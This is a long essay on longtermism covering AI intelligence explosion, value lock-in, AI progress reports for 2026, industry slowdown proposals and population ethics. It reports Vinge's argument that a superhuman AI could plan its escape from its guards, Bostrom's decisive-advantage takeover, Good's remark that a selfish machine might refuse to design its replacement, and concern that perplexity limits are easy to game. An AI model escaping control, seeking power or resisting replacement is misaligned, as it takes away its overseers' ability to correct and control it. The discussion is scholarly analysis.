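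Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year limits the effect to 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. A one-percentage-point increase in safety would then be worth one century instead of 10,000 centuries, even if the risk of extinction had fallen to one in a million per century.

Tarsney's point should weaken the case for preventing extinction less than the case for reforming a government or spreading an idea. Many events could undo a reform, such as a war, an invention or a new religious movement. But if humanity died out, little could make up for the loss except another intelligent species evolving on Earth or arriving from elsewhere, and either could take many millions of years.

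Nobody knows q, and as with extinction risk, the lowest plausible values dominate the average. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and give the other 10 per cent to 1 in 100,000. The expected duration is then

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,900 years,

and more than nine tenths of it comes from the less likely rate. If value grows with the cube of time as people spread through space, the total for a given rate is proportional to 1/q⁴, and the unlikely rate contributes about 11 million times as much as the likely one. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may survive the problem of unforeseen events, but that it may have to rely either on debatable claims about the far future or on a willingness to let small probabilities of enormous gains decide what we do.

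## Artificial intelligence as the start or the end of posthuman life

In Tarsney's model, unforeseen events gradually erase the effects of what people do now. Artificial intelligence could make some effects last, because machines might keep a government or a set of values unchanged for far longer than people ever have. AI is also the largest danger in Ord's estimates, and Rees expects the posthumans who spread through space to be electronic. People have argued since the 1950s that machines will decide humanity's future, but they have disagreed about how.

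### From ultraintelligent machines to superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one. This would set off an "explosion" and leave machines to solve the remaining problems of science. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important that the machines aim to serve people. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

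In his best-known paper, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Building that first machine is therefore the decisive moment, since people might not get a second attempt. Good thought it would probably be built in the twentieth century.

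The roboticist Hans Moravec relied more on the falling price of computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain, then extended the price trend to see when such a computer would be affordable. He regarded the resulting robots as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and eventually replace humans. For him, the turning point is when this inheritance frees culture from its need for human bodies. He welcomed this, and imagined that people who wanted to keep up could have a robot surgeon replace their brains, layer by layer, with a computer simulation.

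In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or changes to human biology. People solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen instead of waiting to see who survives. Vinge thought superhuman minds would outpace us by a similar margin.

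Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent this. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have almost two years to plan its escape for every minute that passed for them. But he thought people would have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", so their influence would be greatest just before the change. If he was wrong, he expected improvements in computer hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that AI developers have increased the computation used in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

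Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the speed of the explosion as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. A project that reached this stage ahead of its rivals might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. Bostrom compared our position in relation to such a system to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

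In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns on investment, where thinking is both the investment and the return. Suppose an AI system takes a year to double its own research ability, and doubling its ability halves the time it needs for any piece of work. How fast it improves after that depends on how much harder each further doubling is.

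- If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the whole series takes only two years.
- If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year and growth is steady.
- If each takes three times as much, the times are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and progress slows down.

Physical limits would eventually stop the first series, but it could go a long way before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from past gains in software efficiency that there is a roughly even chance that AI research would speed itself up in this way.

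### Extinction with and without a successor

A nuclear war or an engineered disease that killed everyone would leave no successor, but machines that displaced humanity would themselves be one. To keep running, they would have to generate power, mine metals and make computer chips, and a civilisation that can do all this on Earth has much of what it needs to leave the planet. Losing control of the future to AI could therefore be both a catastrophe for people and the start of posthuman life in space.

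Whether AI could carry on after human extinction depends on timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories, power plants and more robots without human labour. Until then, machines will depend on people for repairs, so an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working. AI could also contribute to extinction without being able to replace humanity, for instance if a terrorist used it to design a virus.

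The distinction between losing humanity and losing all intelligent life can change which danger looks worst. Ord put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten for AI and about one in thirty for engineered pandemics. If, purely for illustration, nine tenths of AI catastrophes left a lasting machine civilisation, AI would have only a 1 per cent chance of leaving the future without intelligent life. The figure for pandemics would be about 3.3 per cent if all of those catastrophes left nobody. For someone who cares about human survival, AI would still be about three times as dangerous as pandemics. Which ranking matters more depends partly on whether the machines' lives would have any value.

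AI takeover is also a poor explanation for why we see no other civilisations. If machines usually replaced their makers, the machines should have spread instead.

### How values could become permanent

Governments change because rulers die, their supporters change sides and rivals defeat them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that machines that can do everything people can could remove these causes of change.

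Such machines could first store a set of values without error. Suppose that 11 sites each hold a copy of a document a million bits long. Once a year, machines compare the copies and settle any disagreement by majority. If each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing during the year, six copies of the same bit must go wrong together to defeat the majority. The chance of that is about

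462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁴,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of 11. Over the 10¹⁴ years for which ordinary stars will shine, the chance of even one lasting error in the whole document is about

10⁶ × 10¹⁴ × 5 × 10⁻³⁴ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The values would also need someone to enforce them. Dictators today rely on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an automated army could be completely loyal. Its owners could copy a trusted AI system as often as they liked, have the copies check one another, and use the original to replace any that began to change.

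Finally, the regime would need to have no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The period in which this kind of lock-in began would be decisive, because the first such regime could stop anyone from founding another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine lock-in without a dictatorship, through treaties that machines enforce even after both sides regret signing them, or through a world government whose constitution lasts because no other state competes with it.

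Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this is the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' later report is much more thorough, but it covers what would be technically feasible, which is very different from what is likely.

A document is also easier to preserve than its meaning. A constitution that protects "persons" doesn't settle how many votes to give a mind that has split into a thousand copies. The regime could keep the original AI system and ask it, but a mind from the distant past would have to learn about the new situation before it could answer, and learning might change its values. Majority voting among copies also wouldn't correct a flaw that every copy had from the start.

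Researchers also have no agreed way to give an advanced AI system the values they intend. If they fail, the machines might lock in goals that nobody chose. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to keep its risk of collapse below about seven in ten million a year. Lock-in for a few thousand years requires much less reliability, but would be brief compared with the whole future.

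### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could force many lasting decisions into a short period even if nobody loses control of it. The number of human researchers, adjusted for their productivity, grows by about 4 per cent a year. Developers make AI models about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and add about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. If both trends continue, the effective number of AI researchers grows by a factor of

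10 × 2.5 = 25

a year. An AI workforce equal to 1 per cent of the human one would match it in less than a year and a half and be a hundred times larger less than a year and a half after that.

Research gets harder as a field advances, and a thousand people working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times as much as one. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade, a little less than doubling every year, to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. In their cautious projection, AI research effort grows fivefold a year from the point when AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

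They accept that thinking can't replace a drug trial or a particle accelerator, and allow for a further tenfold increase in effort to make up for slow experiments. They still consider a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. Whether that progress produced new weapons or starships would depend on the slower fields.

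A major worry is that people would not think and decide faster as technology sped up. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

One decision would be how to handle claims to space. A company or country that built the first industry in space could gain enough energy and material to dominate everyone else without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that defending a star system may be easier than conquering one, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely. They want governments to agree on rules before anyone has a lead they would want to protect.

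This is a better reason than the expansion of the universe to think the present might be decisive. By Ord's figures, humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting a thousand years to settle other galaxies, but a group that waited while its rivals set out could lose nearly everything. The conclusion depends on self-copying probes, which nobody has built, and on the first settlers keeping their claims for millions of years.

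### Where AI stands in December 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. But we can't tell from the index how close any model is to replacing a researcher.

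The length of tasks that AI can complete is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures this as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives about 30 seconds for the best model in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. The length therefore doubled between ten and eleven times in about four years.

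METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its November report, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

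Epoch's October test had less dramatic results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but their best result was only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. In another Epoch test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models scored 65 per cent on tasks from the group's own work.

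METR's result and Epoch's are compatible, because AI can speed up research without having good ideas of its own. If researchers spend a tenth of their time choosing what to try, and AI can't help with that, doing everything else instantly would make research at most ten times faster. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made fewer than a tenth of the decisions about the direction of its research. But the decisions people made may be the ones that matter most, and a self-sustaining explosion would require AI to make those well too. Epoch's test covered only one technique, so it is limited evidence of how far AI is from doing so.

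Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. The AI researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed in 2023 also gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers within a decade or two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that its models have crossed its threshold for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. The survey is three years old, and Altman has a commercial interest in sounding confident. Good's forecast for the twentieth century also shows that someone can describe a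 plausible mechanism and still get the date wrong.

### The view that institutions will set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different picture in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon it affects the world. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, a hospital may need new liability rules and retrained staff before it can rely on even an excellent diagnostic model.

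Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. A developer can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly judge whether a new research programme is good.

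*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, provides some direct evidence for this gap. It describes two case studies that used unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. A test that checked only whether the code ran could have counted both as successes.

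If institutions set the pace, no single year or company is likely to decide the long-run future. Courts, voters and competitors would have decades to notice and correct mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour reforming institutions, and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. This century could still be important, but more in the way the industrial revolution was.

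Their argument is strong for hospitals and governments but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. METR observed the doubling of speed inside one such company. An intelligence explosion could therefore start before the rest of the economy had adapted to earlier models. It would still need chips, electricity and factories to have much effect on the physical world, and those depend on slower organisations. Much of the disagreement would disappear if AI became as good at open-ended research as it is at checkable tasks, or if several more years passed without that happening.

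### Attempts to slow down

Some people building AI now want to slow it down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

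Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

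Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is

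e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If so, companies could stay within the limits on paper while their models became more dangerous.

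Vinge expected competition to defeat any attempt at restraint. He did not foresee that two leading companies would say publicly, as they now do, that they would accept common limits. But a company acting alone can achieve little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are about equally capable, so a long pause by either would put the other ahead. An agreement would also have to cover models that anyone can download. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best of these are only six or seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity.

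Slowing down AI development would lose very little of the long-run future, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly. The delay would mostly harm people alive now, including patients waiting for the treatments that Amodei hopes AI will discover.

Governments could probably enforce a limit today, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, it will fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five years, so a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 400. Each year without an agreement would therefore make a limit on that level of ability harder to enforce.

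## Whether a vast posthuman future would be good

Limits on AI might help protect the long future, but the argument also depends on premise 4, that losing this future would matter. Physics and forecasting can't test that premise because it depends on what makes an outcome good. Supporters and critics of longtermism still disagree about that in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

### If future people are never born

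On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it, so every extra good life improves the world. Person-affecting views, which Parfit rejected, hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so it is no loss if future people are never born.

Suppose that a disease kills all eight billion people alive, who would otherwise have lived for another 40 years on average. They lose

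8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of life.

Suppose a disease could kill all 8 billion people alive today, who would otherwise live about 3.2 × 10¹¹ more years in total. A person-affecting view counts only those years. The total view also counts the years that later generations would have lived, which number 10¹⁸ on Bostrom's lowest estimate, about three million times as many. Making the disease one percentage point less likely is therefore worth about 10¹⁶ years on the total view. On a person-affecting view it is worth 3.2 × 10⁹ years, as much as saving 80 million living people.

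That would still be an enormous achievement. Bostrom concludes from a similar calculation that, on person-affecting views, extinction would be a disaster comparable to world poverty or hunger, very important but not more important than everything else. These views also reverse Parfit's ranking, because on them killing the first 99 per cent of people does 99 times as much harm as killing the last 1 per cent.

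The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have twice as much, so the total view ranks their world higher. Many people find this hard to accept. But according to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, almost everyone accepts some trade of quality for quantity. For example, a world of eight billion people seems better than a world with one slightly happier person.

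Person-affecting views have a different problem. Most people who think creating happy lives is neutral also think creating miserable ones is bad. This asymmetry seems to favour extinction, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest is no reason to create them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses examples to explain why the asymmetry does not imply that extinction would be better.

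| Outcome | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never born |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people have more total wellbeing and share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Ann is worse off in C. Adding supposedly neutral lives can therefore offset a harm, and happy future lives might offset miserable ones in the same way.

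Lives whose creation is neutral can also offset benefits. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, compares extinction with world peace followed by a long future. Peace would greatly benefit everyone alive, and the people born later would have excellent lives. But if creating those lives is neutral, they can cancel the benefit, so that peace is no better overall than extinction. This is harder to believe than the claim that extra happy lives have some value. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that critics of longtermism would do better to dispute its empirical claims than its moral ones, because rejecting it on moral grounds has such serious drawbacks.

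### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after our own deaths. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He expects many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, and perhaps in much else. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, reports Scheffler's conclusion that, without realising it, we value the future even more than the present.

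This reason to want humanity to continue is equally strong whether ten billion or 10³⁸ people come after us, but it supports a very long future less clearly than a moderately long one. A cancer researcher needs successors for a few generations, but the work probably wouldn't seem pointless if humanity ended in a million years. Masny discusses a related account by the philosopher Knutzen, in which extinction would leave projects such as science unfinished. That reason to continue would disappear if people ever completed science.

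Others value humanity as they might value a great painting, which they would want to keep even if a replacement would be better. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this attitude. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. People are also destroying other things worth keeping. Recent extinction rates among mammals and birds are at least as high as those in the five great mass extinctions.

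Another possibility is that excellence matters most. Parfit thought that this, too, favoured survival. But if the average standard is what counts, a long and comfortable future could lower it. Mogensen compares this to Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film director, which might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*.

### Whether later lives count for less

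Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of the 2025 collection, shows how much even a tiny discount matters. If each year counts for 0.01 per cent less than the year before, our interests count for

1 / 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³

times as much as those of people in a million years.

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey rejected such discounting in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), calling it "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weakness of the imagination. Three years earlier, he had told a private Cambridge society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this was "almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, is convinced by the explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal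 attitude while the paper concerned public policy.

Parfit's essay *The Further Future* considers deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for as much as nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years (Parfit's own figure was over a billion). He accepts that predictions about the distant future are more likely to be wrong, for instance because someone may invent a cure. That is a reason to assign the deaths a lower probability, but it doesn't make them less bad if they happen. Riedener adds a case in which the whole universe freezes tonight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. The delay would give you no less reason to buy a present for a birthday "tomorrow".

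Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* suggests that philosophers have neglected a better reason for discounting, based on our special obligations to those closest to us. But Riedener points out that this could reduce our concern for distant descendants only to the level we owe living strangers. Helping a quadrillion living strangers would still seem more urgent than almost anything else.

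### Whether posthumans would carry on what we value

Protecting the long future does not mean keeping humanity as it is. Rees quotes Darwin's remark that no living species will preserve "its unaltered likeness" into the distant future. The question is whether the beings who replace us would still have what makes human life worth continuing.

Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) answered writers who feared that redesigning human nature would destroy human dignity. Dignity can mean the moral status that every person has, or an excellence that some people have more of than others. Bostrom argued that posthumans could have both kinds, and that recognising their moral status need not lower ours, just as giving rights to more groups of people has not made the others less worthy. He also denied that a trait is good because it is natural, since cancer and dementia are natural too. He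 suggested that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer.

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate improvements to human abilities but rejects radical ones. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not another. For instance, a mind that could see every chess game through to its end would get nothing from a close match. If so, posthumans could flourish by their own standards while everything we care about disappeared.

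Bernard Williams responded to philosophers who compare favouring humans with racism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which to judge us, so human values have to start from human concerns. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and said that a human who heard their argument would still have to decide which side to be on.

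Williams gives people a reason to resist replacement by strangers or by machines that seize control. His argument has less force against slow changes that our descendants choose, because those changes have no opposing sides. Mogensen suggests judging successors partly by how their values came to differ from ours. By that test, a society whose values changed through open argument could be a true successor even if its members had very strange bodies, while a population that a company had designed to love its owners would not be.

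Riedener thinks we would have weaker reasons to promote posthuman lives even if they were excellent. He imagines posthumans who can sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. We can't appreciate that art, so he finds something inauthentic about working to bring it about. He assumes that a good life consists of more than pleasure, and concedes that the argument would be much weaker if pleasure were all that mattered. He also thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

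### Whether electronic minds would feel anything

In his 2018 book *On the Future*, Rees writes that the posthuman future would seem bleak if our electronic successors are "zombies", which behave intelligently but experience nothing. If they are conscious, he sees no reason not to welcome that future. We may not be able to tell which is true from behaviour alone, since a machine trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

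Whether a posthuman future would be good depends largely on whether consciousness requires biology. According to an abstract published by the Global Priorities Institute, the rough idea is that AI consciousness is impossible if the two are linked closely enough and more likely to be possible if they aren't, though researchers need to specify the link more clearly. Consciousness might not be the only thing that matters. Mogensen notes that some philosophers would give moral status to a being with preferences but no experiences. A galaxy of unconscious machines could then still contain something of value, though the more common view is that it would be worth no more than an empty galaxy.

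The total view gives an uncomfortable answer here. Bostrom's estimates allow 10¹⁵ times as many electronic minds as biological people, so even a one-in-a-million chance that electronic minds are conscious would make them the better bet by a factor of

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁹.

A civilisation that followed this advice would almost certainly fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. But it could study consciousness for a thousand years before deciding and lose almost none of the galaxies it could reach.

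### A vast future that is bad

Magnus Vinding argues in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) that happiness for some people cannot make up for extreme suffering for others. If he is right, a larger future could be worse even if most people in it are happy. If 1 per cent of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives were miserable, about a thousand times as many people would be miserable as have ever lived. Suffering on Earth will end when the oceans boil away, but it could continue elsewhere if people settle around other stars.

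Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion in 2018 without relying on Vinding's ethics. Torres argued that settlers on distant worlds would evolve into different species with different values. Messages between them would take years or centuries, so no common government could keep the peace, and each group might attack for fear of being attacked first. This is a serious possibility, but the same distances might protect settlers if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer.

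Suffering could also spread without war. *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025) includes Heather Browning's account of the chapter on animals she wrote with Walter Veit for the 2025 book. People kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived. Settlers might take farming with them, or create wild ecosystems on new planets. Electronic minds could be at even greater risk, because an owner could copy one that suffers as easily as one that doesn't.

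Suppose that a miserable life is as bad as k happy lives are good. The future is then bad overall if the share of miserable lives is more than

1 / (1 + k).

If one good life can offset one miserable life, more than half of all lives would have to be miserable for the future to be bad overall, but if it takes 99 good lives, just over 1 per cent would be enough. A rich civilisation could presumably afford to prevent nearly all suffering, and few people want suffering for its own sake. But factory farming shows that people will tolerate a great deal of it when the victims have no power and the products are cheap.

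None of this justifies violence. Knutsson, who defends the view that an empty world could be better, thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, but says nobody should advocate or use violence. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that giving priority to extreme suffering doesn't necessarily make extinction desirable overall, because someone can combine that priority with other values. Human extinction would also leave nobody able to help suffering wild animals.

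### Why survival may secure only part of the value

A future could avoid these horrors and still be much worse than it might have been. MacAskill develops this idea in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with little suffering among animals or machines. They argue that even this might achieve only a small part of what is possible.

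A good future could still fall far short of the best possible one. On the total view, an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value that the reachable galaxies could hold. A single mistake could also spoil an otherwise excellent future. A galaxy of machines in constant bliss would be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but a near-total waste if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship.

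MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by multiplying several scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future is worth

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. This assumes that the scores are independent. A society wise enough to get one thing right would probably get others right too. If all five scores were always equal, the average would be 1/6, or about 0.17. That is over five times higher, but still far from ideal.

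MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on most views that put an upper limit on value, relatively small flaws can make a future much worse, even if a common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the limit. If the limit applies to good and bad separately, and one star system can hold enough good to get halfway, then one star system of equally bad things would cancel half the maximum value, however good the other 10²² stars were. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem, but they find that approach implausible for other reasons.

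Life need not be bleak in a future that falls far short of the best feasible one. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, our own world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. Still, by Forethought's figures, raising the value of a surviving world from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best feasible would do as much good as making survival certain.

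### What this century could decide on each view

If events of this century can settle the long-run future, nearly all these views make it important, but for different reasons.

| View | What is at stake this century |
|---|---|
| Total view | Nearly all the good lives there could ever be |
| Person-affecting views | The remaining years of everyone alive |
| Scheffler's view | Successors who give our projects their point |
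| Keeping what is human | Human ways of living, which replacement could end as surely as extinction |
| Priority for suffering | Whether terrible suffering spreads beyond the Earth |
| The narrow target | Whether a surviving civilisation can still become nearly ideal |

Of these, the total view gives by far the strongest reason to prevent extinction, but even it does not always make preventing extinction the top priority. In Tremlett's thread, Gustav Alexandrie says he and Maya Eden calculated that a disaster killing a tenth of all people, and leaving every later generation a tenth smaller, would eliminate as many future lives per person killed as extinction would. Preventing extinction does more good per life saved only if the population would at least partly recover from the smaller disaster. Most of the population models they examined do not predict a recovery.

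The last three views in the table draw attention to decisions that lock-in could make permanent, such as who may settle other stars and what rights electronic minds have. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and the major choices remain open. People who disagree about posthumans could support that aim for now. Someone who expects settlement to multiply suffering might still object, because later generations would be free to choose it.
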